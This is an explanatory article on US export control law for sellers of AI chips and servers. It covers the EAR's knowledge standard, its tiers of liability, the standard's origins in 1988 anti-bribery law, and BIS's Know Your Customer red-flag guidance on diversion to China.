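# What AI hardware sellers must know and ask about their customers under US export law

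## When a seller's knowledge matters in US export law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the United States' rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022, the rules have covered the advanced chips that train and run AI models. A company that sells these chips, or servers containing them, must work out whether a sale needs a government license, which often depends on what the company knows about its customer. The main worry is diversion, which occurs when goods move on to a user, use or country without a required license. Sellers, prosecutors and members of Congress disagree about whether the law requires a seller to look for signs of diversion or only to respond to signs it has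 already seen. Part of that disagreement can be resolved by distinguishing the EAR violations that depend on a seller's knowledge from those that don't.

### What the EAR cover and when a sale needs a license

Under part 736 of the EAR, BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may deal in items subject to the EAR without a license unless the regulations require one. The lawyer Abdelhady (2024), in *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance*, lists the activities subject to the EAR: exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where the user or the use changes within a single foreign country. The rules also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content or are the "direct product" of certain US technology, software or plant. They bind foreign companies that handle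 such goods as much as American ones.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions for transactions that meet set conditions. A seller that needs a license may still get one. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips.

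The oldest kind of control depends on the item and the destination. The seller finds the item's classification number and the government's reasons for controlling it on the Commerce Control List, then checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether the sale needs a license. General Prohibition One, the first of ten in section 736.2(b), enforces this requirement, and its wording does not refer to the seller's state of mind.

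An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods or who the buyer is. Most of these controls are in part 744, and a seller can't use a chart to tell whether one applies, because the customer has the relevant facts. General Prohibition Five therefore forbids a person to "knowingly" send an item to an end use or end user that part 744 prohibits. BIS can also remove any doubt by notifying a company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a license.

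BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule, uses both a destination control and an end-use control. The destination control requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for companies that have a US parent or headquarters. The end-use control, in new section 744.24, requires a license anywhere in the world when there is "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center supplying a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, among others.

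### Who is the exporter of an AI chip

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each may have its own obligations. Chip designers such as Nvidia usually don't own factories. When they send design files to a manufacturer abroad, they are exporting technology, which may need a license.

The manufacturer, called a foundry, makes the chip, and a packaging company then assembles and tests it. If they are in Taiwan, their shipments never enter the United States, but the direct-product rule still brings the chips under the EAR. That rule has its own knowledge test. As BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* worded it in January 2025, a foreign-made advanced chip falls within the rule's destination scope if there is "knowledge" that it is destined to any location worldwide. Anyone who ships a chip has that knowledge. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule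 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also introduced a presumption, which applies to foundries and packagers, that certain advanced chips belong in the most tightly controlled class. Unless they overcome this presumption, they must treat the chips as controlled, whatever the customer has told them.

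A server maker that ships finished machines abroad from California is an exporter. If it ships them from a plant in Taiwan to Japan, it is a reexporter. A distributor in Japan that resells them to Vietnam is also a reexporter, while one that sells them to another firm inside Japan makes an in-country transfer. A server maker's sale to an American distributor is not an export, but the server maker can still break the law if it knows the distributor is about to export the machines illegally.

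The data-center operator has traditionally been the final recipient of the hardware. Since November 19, 2026, an operator can become a transferor without moving any hardware. If it begins to supply significant volumes of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, BIS requires a license for that change of use. The remote user, who rents the computing power over the internet, receives no hardware and so is neither an exporter nor a reexporter. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position by putting duties on those who supply and run the chips. A remote user could still break the rules, because using an illegally exported item is also prohibited.

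### Three tiers of liability

Section 764.2 of the EAR, in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* (Part 764), lists the violations. Most do not mention knowledge. The broadest, 764.2(a), forbids any transaction contrary to the EAR, so a seller that ships without a required license commits a violation even if it misread the chart or its customer deceived it. Lawyers call this strict liability, and in 1993 a federal appeals court upheld it for civil penalties under the EAR.

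Section 764.2(a) imposes strict liability, but only for violating requirements that other sections create. If one of those sections requires a license only when the seller has knowledge, a seller without knowledge does not need that license and does not violate 764.2(a) by selling without it.

The second tier therefore consists of violations that require knowledge. The end-use controls of part 744 generally belong here, although each section has its own terms. So does General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10), which closely resembles section 764.2(e). It forbids a person to sell, transfer, finance, transport, store, use or service an item while knowing of a violation connected with it, whether that violation is past, imminent or only planned. No license exception overrides this prohibition. It also applies well beyond the exporter. In October 2024 BIS issued guidance reminding banks,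 including foreign ones, that financing a transaction can breach it. The EAR define knowledge, in wording that follows a 1988 anti-bribery law, as covering both positive knowledge of a circumstance and awareness of a high probability of it. Such awareness may be inferred from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts.

One provision sets a stricter standard. Anyone who has made a statement or certification to BIS, such as in a license application, must correct it on receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. A seller cannot use its failure to draw the obvious inference as an excuse. But even this provision does not require anyone to look for such information.

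The third tier is criminal violations. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819 (*Penalties*), a person commits a crime by violating the EAR "willfully", which courts have generally taken to require awareness that the conduct was unlawful. A seller that knew where its servers were going but honestly believed that no license was necessary may therefore have committed only a civil violation.

The first two tiers carry the same civil maximum for each violation, which is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. The statute set the fixed sum at $300,000, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* shows it at $374,474 as of August 2026. This is still the 2025 figure, because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the price data needed for the yearly adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director,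 Vought (2026), told agencies to keep the old amounts. The fixed sum hardly matters for AI hardware, because twice the value exceeds it on any transaction above $187,237. For a $10 million shipment of servers, the civil maximum is $20 million. BIS can also revoke licenses and bar a company from exporting, which may be worse than the fine for a hardware maker with customers around the world.

Section 4819 caps the criminal fine at $1 million per violation, far below the civil maximum on a large sale. Prosecution is more serious, however, because of the section's other penalties. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Anyone convicted must forfeit the gross proceeds of the violation, the goods themselves and property used to commit it, and BIS may then deny them export privileges for up to ten years.

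### A buyer with a Chinese parent

Suppose a server maker in Texas ships $10 million worth of machines with top-grade AI chips to a company in Japan, not knowing that the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

The sale needs a license. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 to settle the point. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the requirement covers buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, even if the buyer is somewhere else. Whether the seller's ignorance is a defense depends on where the requirement appears in the EAR, and BIS has moved it.

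The requirement began in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as an end-user control in section 744.23(a)(3). Part 744 controls operate through General Prohibition Five, which includes the word "knowingly", so a seller unaware of the Shanghai parent then had a defense in the text. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule removed the most powerful chips, those with a classification ending in ".a", from section 744.23, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The May 2026 guidance places the requirement for those chips in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Under that section, it applies when the chips "are destined for" such a company. Part 742 controls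 attach to the item, and General Prohibition Five does not govern them, so the move turned a second-tier violation into a first-tier one for the most powerful chips.

The November 2026 rule complicates this a little because it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which had made the move. In the preamble, BIS restates the headquarters requirement as existing law without a knowledge condition, although it attaches one to the new data-center control in the same passage. This is good evidence that BIS regards the headquarters requirement as strict, but it is not conclusive because a preamble is not the operative regulation. The knowledge element still applies to any chips whose requirement is in section 744.23.

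On the strict reading, the Texas company has violated 764.2(a) and faces a civil maximum of $20 million. Its ignorance can reduce the penalty, because the statute allows BIS to scale penalties to the violator's culpability. BIS also treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor. The violation is a crime only if it was willful. As BIS and these firms describe it, the headquarters requirement does not oblige the seller to research who owns its customer, but a seller that skips the research bears the whole risk of being wrong. BIS goes further for the new data-center control, describing "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership as part of complying.

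### An independent buyer that sells the goods on

Now suppose that the Japanese buyer has no Chinese parent and resells the servers to a firm in Shenzhen six weeks after delivery, without a license. The buyer has made an unlawful reexport and is liable regardless of what it knew about American law. The server maker needed no license to ship to that destination and customer, so BIS would have little basis for charging it under 764.2(a). The most likely ground for liability would be General Prohibition Ten, and BIS would have to show that the server maker knew, when it made the sale, that a violation was about to occur or that somebody intended one.

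The two sellers therefore have different incentives. In the sale to the Chinese-owned buyer, ignorance hurts the seller. Here it may be a complete defense, so a company might be tempted to ask nothing. The part of the definition about avoiding facts is meant to remove that temptation.

The line between the two sales is not entirely clear. General Prohibition One depends on the "ultimate destination" of the goods. If the Japanese buyer had arranged the Shenzhen resale before the servers left Texas, BIS could argue that the servers were bound for China all along, that the server maker exported them there without a license, and that its ignorance is no defense to a civil charge. BIS could also rely on Section 764.2(b), which forbids "causing" or "permitting" a violation and does not mention knowledge. But in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS says that "various requirements" of the EAR depend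 on a person's knowledge of certain facts, including the ultimate destination. The text supports either argument, but the one from knowledge seems to fit better when the customer lied to the seller, because otherwise General Prohibition Ten would add little in cases of planned diversion.

If the server maker learns of the resale only after the machines have reached Shenzhen, its original sale does not become unlawful. Under section 764.4, a person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS, so reporting the buyer is voluntary. But the company cannot carry on as before, because General Prohibition Ten also covers violations that have already occurred. If the buyer then sends in a faulty server for warranty repair, and the company knows it came from the Shenzhen shipment, repairing it is itself a violation.

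## 1988 to 1996: how the definition of knowledge was written

BIS took the core of its definition of knowledge from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Congress rewrote that law in 1988, partly because companies complained that they couldn't tell how much they had to find out about their agents abroad. Hardware makers now have a similar problem with their distributors. The words Congress chose and rejected in 1988 help explain the EAR's wording, although BIS made important changes.

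### Congress abandons "reason to know"

The original Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 followed a scandal in which about 435 corporations told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had made improper or questionable payments abroad. Besides direct bribes, the act prohibited payments to a third party by anyone "knowing or having reason to know" that some of the money would go to a foreign official. According to *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988* (Brennan, 1990), lawyers feared that this phrase would make a company liable for agents it had no means of monitoring. No court had interpreted the phrase, so it was unclear whether "reason to know" meant less than actual knowledge, and how much less. The SEC and the Justice Department, which both enforced the act, might have interpreted it differently. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor,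 surveyed companies for a 1981 report, almost half of those that responded rated the wording inadequate.

Defenders of the phrase pointed out that it appeared in 29 provisions of other federal laws. But 13 of those were civil or administrative, while a person who violated the anti-bribery act could go to prison for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* recounts that opponents also argued that many companies had given up foreign operations rather than face the uncertainty.

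Wallace Timmeny, a former deputy director of enforcement at the SEC, thought that the 1977 act could require a company to investigate. He argued that corruption was so common in some countries that any payment to a local agent was a "red flag". A company would have to investigate thoroughly before hiring the agent, or risk a charge of negligent or even reckless violation. On this view, the country alone was enough to create a duty to investigate, even if the company had seen nothing odd about the agent.

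The House of Representatives first proposed separate tests for criminal and civil cases. A criminal conviction would have required awareness or substantial certainty of a bribe, or conscious disregard of a high probability of one. Civil liability would have required only reckless disregard of a "substantial risk." After businesses objected, the House added a defense for companies that had exercised due diligence. The conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills dropped both the civil recklessness test and the due diligence defense, leaving a single "knowing" standard. President Reagan signed the result on August 23, 1988, as six pages of a trade law about four hundred pages long. Because the due diligence defense was dropped, investigating its agents helps a company mainly as evidence of what it believed, not as a defense in itself.

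Under the 1988 text, a person is "knowing" if they are aware or firmly believe that a circumstance exists or that a result is "substantially certain to occur". If an offense requires knowledge that a circumstance exists, it is enough that the person is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

That last rule is almost word for word section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. In the Code's ranking of guilty states of mind, a person acts knowingly if he is aware of a fact, recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if he fails to notice such a risk when he should have. Section 2.02(7) extends "knowingly" to a person who is aware of a high probability that the fact exists, but not to one who merely should have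 been aware.

The conference committee explained its choice in a report that Brennan quotes. "Simple negligence" and "mere foolishness" would not make anyone criminally liable, but "conscious disregard", "willful blindness" and "deliberate ignorance" would. The committee distinguished knowledge from recklessness, but told courts to use a mix of subjective and objective tests. It described the guilty person as someone who "consciously chose not to ask" about what he had reason to believe he would discover, in circumstances where any reasonable person would have realized the truth. The defendant therefore had to have made a deliberate choice, and a manager who missed the obvious through stupidity was not guilty.

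Brennan, who had testified to Congress about an earlier attempt to amend the act, saw the change as a retreat. Brennan thought the new standard was harder for prosecutors to meet and might prevent serious prosecutions altogether.

### From bribes to weapons programs

After the Gulf War, the US government wanted to stop American companies from helping foreign missile, chemical and biological weapons programs, but a company can help such a program with ordinary goods and services. In 1991 the White House announced controls on equipment, chemicals and whole plants. The controls also covered the activities of exporters and citizens "when they know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a weapons program. The White House presented the rules as sensitive to the economic importance of exports. The knowledge condition fits that aim, since companies could keep selling ordinary goods to ordinary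 customers without a license. The words "are informed" correspond to today's is-informed letters.

The high-probability test seems to have passed from anti-bribery law into export control with these rules. Its present place in the EAR dates from the general rewrite of the regulations that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (1995). Much of that proposal concerned organization, including country groups suited to the world after the Cold War and a redesigned Commerce Control List that exporters would read alongside a new country chart. The final version included a part for definitions, part 772, which the source note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019) dates to March 25, 1996.

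### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 772.1 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's published rules defines knowledge of a "circumstance". For a hardware seller, the circumstance might be that a customer will resell its machines to China without a license. In a hypothetical case, a server maker in California sells to a distributor in South Korea and needs no license unless it has that knowledge.

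The definition begins with "positive knowledge" that the circumstance exists. The server maker has this if the distributor admits that it has promised the machines to a buyer in Shenzhen and has no license to send them. Positive knowledge also covers a circumstance that is "substantially certain to occur", a phrase from the 1988 law. For example, the server maker might have seen the freight booking to Shenzhen without knowing the buyer's name.

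The definition next includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS did not attach a percentage to "high". The words "or future occurrence" go beyond both of its models, the Model Penal Code and the 1988 law, in which awareness of a high probability can stand in for knowledge of something that already exists. For the result of a person's conduct, the Code requires awareness that the result is "practically certain", and the 1988 law requires substantial certainty or a firm belief in it. Brennan cites a commentator who noticed that the conference committee had relied on no cases imposing liability for future conduct. BIS avoided this difficulty by expressly covering future events. Diversion usually happens after a seller ships, so a rule that required near-certainty about future events would have let many sellers escape liability.

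BIS also left out of the EAR an exception that appears in both models. Under that exception, a person who actually believes that a circumstance does not exist lacks knowledge of it, even if he is aware of a high probability that it does. The omission may not matter often. If the Korean distributor gives a convincing explanation for a suspicious order, the server maker can argue, without relying on the exception, that it no longer saw a high probability of diversion. The omission hurts a seller that recognized a high probability of diversion but talked itself into believing the customer anyway. That seller would have a defense under the anti-bribery law if a court accepted its belief as genuine, but apparently not under the text of the EAR.

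BIS has to prove awareness, but people rarely write down that they were aware of something illegal. Under the rest of the definition, awareness therefore "is inferred" from either of two kinds of behavior.

One kind of evidence of awareness is "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person". Suppose the server maker's sales manager reads in an email that the distributor's only customer has closed its Korean data center and is hiring engineers in Shenzhen. If the manager understands why this matters and processes the order anyway, BIS can use the email to prove awareness. The wording resembles the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, where a person "consciously disregards" a risk. But the EAR refers to disregarding known facts, and it treats the disregard as evidence of awareness rather than a substitute for it.

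The other is "willful avoidance of facts", which does not require the manager to have the incriminating information. For example, the distributor might offer a list of its customers, and the manager might tell it not to send one. Avoidance is evidence of awareness because a person can only avoid a fact on purpose if he has some idea of what he would find. A manager who never thinks of asking for the list has therefore not willfully avoided it.

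It is harder to say whether the definition covers a company whose general policy is not to collect the names of its distributors' customers. The company has chosen to know less, but it may have no particular reason to suspect the Korean distributor, and BIS would have to show that the company was aware of a high probability of this diversion rather than of diversion in general. Much would depend on why the company adopted the policy. An internal message saying that customer lists "only cause problems" would be far more damaging than one about protecting distributors' trade secrets.

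How much room a seller has to offer such explanations may depend on the word "is" in the EAR, which says that awareness "is" inferred from disregard or avoidance of facts. In 2023 the Commerce Department used nearly the same formula in rules for companies that accept federal subsidies to build chip plants, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Knowingly* (2023) provides that awareness "can be" inferred. A judge applying that version may hear the evidence and decline to draw the inference. The EAR probably allows the same choice, although a strict reading of "is" would require the judge to find knowledge once BIS proved willful avoidance, whatever else the evidence showed. An inference is normally a conclusion that someone draws from evidence, and BIS could have written that avoidance "constitutes" knowledge if it had wanted to require that finding.

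### What "reason to know" means in the EAR

In parentheses near the beginning of the definition of "knowledge" in section 772.1, BIS lists "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the term, so the same definition applies wherever one of these phrases appears in the EAR. This is the most difficult part of the definition because "reason to know" in many other laws concerns what a reasonable person would have realized, while the rest of this definition concerns what a particular person was aware of.

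Two resellers each have a $40 million order for AI servers from a buyer that registered as a company three weeks ago and wants delivery to a freight forwarder's warehouse. An experienced manager at one reseller concludes that the servers are probably going to China illegally, and sells them anyway. A new manager at the other suspects nothing. On a subjective reading of the definition, only the experienced manager has knowledge, but on an objective reading both do, provided that a reasonable seller would have reached the same conclusion as the experienced manager.

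BIS gave some support to the objective reading. A control on exports for nuclear uses once applied to exporters who "know or have reason to know" of the use, and BIS shortened this to "know". In a footnote to section 744.2 (in a copy of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations from about 2005), BIS told exporters that the new wording did not "lessen or otherwise change" their responsibilities. If the old wording held exporters to the standard of a reasonable person, the new wording presumably did too. A defender of the objective reading can add that the definition uses the word "includes", so it may cover kinds of knowledge it does not describe. It would also be odd for BIS to list "reason to know" without giving it any of its usual meaning.

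However, the footnote can also support the opposite conclusion. BIS did not mention a reasonable person. Its reason for saying that nothing had changed was that part 772 already defined both phrases together and that the definition "encompasses more than positive knowledge". That is also true on the subjective reading, because awareness of a high probability is more than positive knowledge.

The rest of the definition favors the subjective reading. "Awareness", "conscious", "known to a person" and "willful" all describe the seller's own state of mind. If "knowledge" already included whatever a reasonable seller would have realized, BIS would have little need to infer awareness from disregard or avoidance. Also, a term listed as a variant of a defined word would normally take its meaning from the definition rather than add a new meaning.

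In other parts of the EAR, BIS has explicitly made a seller's ignorance count against the seller. One example is the "reasonably prudent person" test for correcting statements to BIS. A stronger example is the missile controls in the same 2005 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations. They required a license when an exporter knew that an item was for rockets or unmanned aircraft in certain countries but was "unable to determine" their range, so the exporter had to find out the range or apply for a license. Section 772.1 contains nothing like this. BIS's 2004 proposal to add a "reasonable person" standard, which opens its *Record of Comments*, is further evidence that the existing text did not clearly have one. The Supreme Court's 2011 Global-Tech decision on willful blindness in patent law supports the same reading by analogy.

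The chip-subsidy rules of 2023 repeat most of the EAR definition but omit "reason to know". The Treasury Department's rules on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology include it. *Knowledge* (2024), their definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and, as a separate third item, "reason to know".

| Text | What the "high probability" relates to | Exception for actual belief | Treatment of "reason to know" |
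|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(7) | An existing fact | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Anti-bribery law as amended in 1988 | An existing circumstance | Yes | Deleted |
| EAR, section 772.1 | An existing or future circumstance | No | A variant of "knowledge" |
| Chip-subsidy rules, 15 CFR 231.106 | An existing or future circumstance | No | Not mentioned |
| Outbound-investment rules, 31 CFR 850.216 | An existing or future circumstance | No | A separate kind of knowledge |

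Treasury seems to have worked from the EAR text. It kept the parenthesis about variants but gave only "know" as an example. It then listed "reason to know" as an alternative to awareness of a high probability, which would have been redundant if Treasury thought such awareness already covered reason to know. This is the clearest sign that officials can tell the two ideas apart and can write a rule containing both.

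Still, Treasury's drafting in 2024 is weak evidence of what the Commerce Department meant in 1996. Treasury may only have been spelling out what it took the EAR to mean. The chip-subsidy definition is even weaker evidence. Commerce may have left out "reason to know" in 2023 because it wanted a test of awareness alone, which would suggest that the phrase does add something to the EAR. The simpler explanation is that Commerce was defining "knowingly", and "reason to know" is not a natural variant of that word.

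On balance, the subjective reading is better. It gives effect to every part of the definition, while the objective reading depends on a phrase in parentheses and a footnote that does not quite support it. But the 1988 conference report shows why the two readings are hard to separate in practice. Nobody can observe the new manager's thoughts, so BIS would try to prove awareness by showing how obvious the signs were, which amounts to arguing that a reasonable seller would have noticed them. A large chipmaker with a compliance department would have trouble convincing anyone that it had missed the signs, though a three-person reseller might be believed.

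Even the objective reading would not necessarily require a seller to look for information. Lawyers usually distinguish "reason to know", which covers what a reasonable person would conclude from facts already in hand, from "should have known", which can include facts that a reasonable person would have looked for and found. On the objective reading, the new manager would be at fault for failing to understand the order on his desk, but a further rule would be needed to put him at fault for failing to research the buyer.

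### Carlson and Huneke on the reach of "high probability"

Some export lawyers think companies worry too little about the current definition. Carlson and Huneke's 2024 article *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* describes awareness of a high probability as "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". In their view, an exporter that blocks only the sales it knows to be illegal has misunderstood the law. They suggest the practical test is what the exporter really thought was happening.

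Their main evidence is the history of the anti-bribery law, which has used the same test since 1988. Prosecutors have proved awareness under that law with circumstantial evidence, as in United States v. Kozeny, which a federal appeals court decided in 2011. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that sales of state property in such countries were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly before, and he had put shell companies between himself and the partner. None of this directly proved that he knew of a bribe. Cases like this suggest that Brennan was too pessimistic in 1990 about what prosecutors could do with the new standard.

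Kozeny shows that circumstantial evidence can go a long way toward proving knowledge, but the test still depends on the defendant's own state of mind. The defendant knew about the corruption and the press reports, and he was responsible for the shell companies. A seller that had read nothing about its customer and taken no steps to distance itself would be in a different position.

Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to build similar cases from its published warnings. They list eight sets of guidance, from BIS's standing list of red flags to joint notices that several departments issued in 2022 and 2023, and argue that after so many, an exporter could hardly pretend not to appreciate the risks. Their argument is persuasive for large exporters, whose lawyers read such notices. But section 772.1 requires awareness of a particular circumstance, so BIS would still need to connect the general pattern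 described in a notice to facts about the sale that the seller knew or avoided learning.

Their advice also goes further than the definition. They write that when red flags are present, an exporter can proceed safely only after due diligence that establishes "actual knowledge" that evasion will not happen. This may be a sensible way to stay out of trouble, and they acknowledge that a company might defeat an aggressive theory in court only after a long and expensive investigation. But as a statement of law, it reverses the burden of proof. BIS has to prove that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion. A seller that was honestly uncertain, or thought diversion possible but unlikely, lacks knowledge even if it could not have ruled diversion out.

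Carlson and Huneke also describe "reason to know" and "should have known", which appear in US sanctions law, as less "elastic" than "high probability". This is hard to reconcile with the 1980s, when companies lobbied against "reason to know" because it seemed to have no clear limit, and Congress replaced it with a test that it meant to be narrower. A reasonable seller would realize almost anything that an actual seller with the same information realizes is highly probable, but the actual seller often misses things that a reasonable one would realize. Carlson and Huneke may mean that enforcers have been more inventive with the high-probability test in practice. A summary of their later article, *Looking through a Glass Onion* (2025), praises the definition for its "simplicity and clarity", which seems generous, since the definition leaves the meaning of "reason to know" open.

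The argument is stronger against sellers who rely on technicalities. In one example, an exporter's customer is added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that cannot receive specified goods without a license. The exporter redirects its shipments to the customer's newly formed subsidiary, which is not yet on the list. The exporter may be able to show that it checked the subsidiary's name and found nothing. But if its managers realize that the listed parent will very probably end up with the goods, they have knowledge of that under section 772.1, despite the clean search result.

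## The "Know Your Customer" guidance: when a seller must ask questions

The definition of knowledge determines when a seller is liable, but it gives little help in handling a suspicious order. For that, exporters turn to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the "Know Your Customer" guidance that accompanies the EAR. It sets out six steps for handling a suspicious transaction and lists warning signs, called red flags. The guidance is also BIS's closest answer to whether a seller must look for problems. Generally, a seller need not do so unless something about the sale is already suspicious.

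BIS developed the guidance and the original red flags in the mid-1980s, according to its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposed rule that it withdrew in 2006. The guidance became part of the EAR in the March 1996 rewrite. For a long time BIS presented it mainly as help with weapons controls, and the 2008 web version, *Know Your Customer Guidance*, still opened with exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It now covers any requirement that depends on what a person knows about a transaction. The steps have hardly changed. BIS illustrates them with a bakery ordering lasers, but they also apply to orders for AI servers.

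### From red flag to decision

The seller first decides whether there are any red flags, which BIS defines as abnormal circumstances indicating that goods may be going to an inappropriate use, user or destination. BIS's examples are meant to show what should cause "reasonable suspicion" of a violation, a much lower standard than the "high probability" in the definition of knowledge. A seller can therefore see a red flag without having knowledge, and most of the guidance is about what it should do in that case.

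Seven of the original twelve red flags concern the buyer:

- It is reluctant to discuss what the product is for.
- The product does not fit its line of business, as with the bakery and the lasers.
- It has little or no business background.
- It offers cash for an expensive item that would normally call for financing.
- It does not know how the product performs but wants it anyway.
- It declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
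- When asked, it is evasive about whether it will use the product at home or export it.

Four red flags concern the shipment: vague delivery dates or an out-of-the-way destination, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, an abnormal route, and packaging that doesn't suit the shipping method or destination. The last red flag is a product too advanced for the country receiving it, such as chipmaking equipment bound for a country with no electronics industry.

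A seller would notice most of these while taking and filling an order. BIS says the list is illustrative, so a circumstance can be a red flag without appearing on it. By January 2026 BIS had extended the list to 29 entries, and most of the new ones are about chips. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the last entry out of force until January 10, 2027.

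If there is a red flag, BIS tells sellers they have "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances" and to ask about the end use, end user or ultimate destination. If there is no red flag, and no express requirement elsewhere in the EAR, BIS says there is "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer has said. The seller can then rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in export documents.

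This no-duty rule is central to the guidance, and it has two limits. A seller need not gather information, but any information "that comes to your firm" counts, even if it did not come from the customer. In 2004 BIS gave the example of a credit report that a seller runs on a new customer. The rule also makes an exception for express requirements. License applicants, for instance, must obtain documents about the transaction, and BIS's chip rules have added other duties since 2022.

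The rule determines when a seller must ask questions, not whether the seller is liable. The Texas server maker with the Chinese-owned buyer may have had no duty to ask and still have violated the EAR.

Checking a customer's name against government lists of restricted parties is a partial exception in practice. The regulation does not include this check among its six steps, but the current web version, BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, says exporters should do it. The check is easy. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, says the US government combines the lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments in one Consolidated Screening List and updates it daily.

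### Self-blinding and what employees know

The third step, "Do not self-blind", is meant to keep sellers from exploiting the no-duty rule by arranging never to see a red flag. BIS tells firms not to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, for example by having their sales force tell customers not to discuss the end use, end user or destination.

A seller may therefore choose not to seek information, but it may not block information it would receive in the normal course of its business. A parts distributor that has never asked where its parts end up has blocked nothing. A server maker that usually collects an installation address because its engineers have to visit, but stops collecting it for certain resellers, is probably blocking information.

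BIS warns that a policy of avoiding unfavorable information will not protect a company and will usually count as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case, which increases the penalty for a violation that BIS has proved by other means. BIS's 2004 proposal would have treated such a policy as evidence of knowledge, which would have helped prove the violation itself. BIS withdrew the proposal, but losing that wording made little difference because the definition of knowledge already allows knowledge to be inferred from willful avoidance of facts.

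The fourth step is to make sure employees know how to handle red flags, because the law treats some of what they know as known by the company (imputation). BIS warns that this can make a firm liable, and it does not limit the warning to senior employees. If a sales representative learns that a customer's real buyer is in Shenzhen and tells nobody, BIS may argue that the company knew, even though its compliance department approved the sale in good faith.

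Large companies can also miss facts that look bad only in combination, because each employee may see just one of them and think it not worth reporting. For example, a salesperson might know that the buyer is new, an engineer that the buyer's site can't run the machines, and a shipping clerk that the delivery address has changed to a freight forwarder's warehouse.

BIS refers to knowledge possessed by "an employee" and does not explain whether the agency may combine what several employees know. Doing so is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires awareness, because if nobody at the company knew all the relevant facts, it is doubtful that anybody was aware of a high probability of diversion.

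BIS, however, also tells firms to set up procedures that bring such information to responsible senior officials, and warns that failing to do so "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding". The company's failure to connect the facts would then count against it. This stretches the idea of self-blinding, because companies are not usually disorganized on purpose. The argument would work best against a company whose managers had heard about the gap in its procedures and left it open, perhaps because closing it would have meant losing sales.

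### Deciding whether to go ahead

After its inquiry, the seller reevaluates what it has learned and decides whether it can explain or justify the red flag. In 2004 BIS gave the example of a customer that suddenly changes its delivery instructions. The seller could resolve the flag by establishing that a fire had recently damaged the original site. A good answer therefore explains the specific red flag, and the seller has some reason to believe it.

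BIS warns that a seller who can't explain the red flag and ships anyway runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". The phrase is in the past tense because officials decide years later what a company knew on the day it shipped. BIS calls this a risk because an unresolved red flag is not in itself knowledge.

In the sixth step, BIS tells a seller that still has "reasons for concern" either to drop the sale or to submit all the relevant information, usually in a license application, and wait. Kawasaki and colleagues add that the seller can ask for an advisory opinion. Reasons for concern fall well short of knowledge, so BIS is asking sellers to hold back some sales that they could probably complete lawfully.

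### Is the duty to inquire binding?

The supplement says near the start that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", but it also tells exporters that they have a "duty" to check out red flags. BIS repeats the disclaimer on its website but describes the duty in stronger terms, as a duty to "exercise due diligence" and to "ensure" an appropriate end use, end user or destination.

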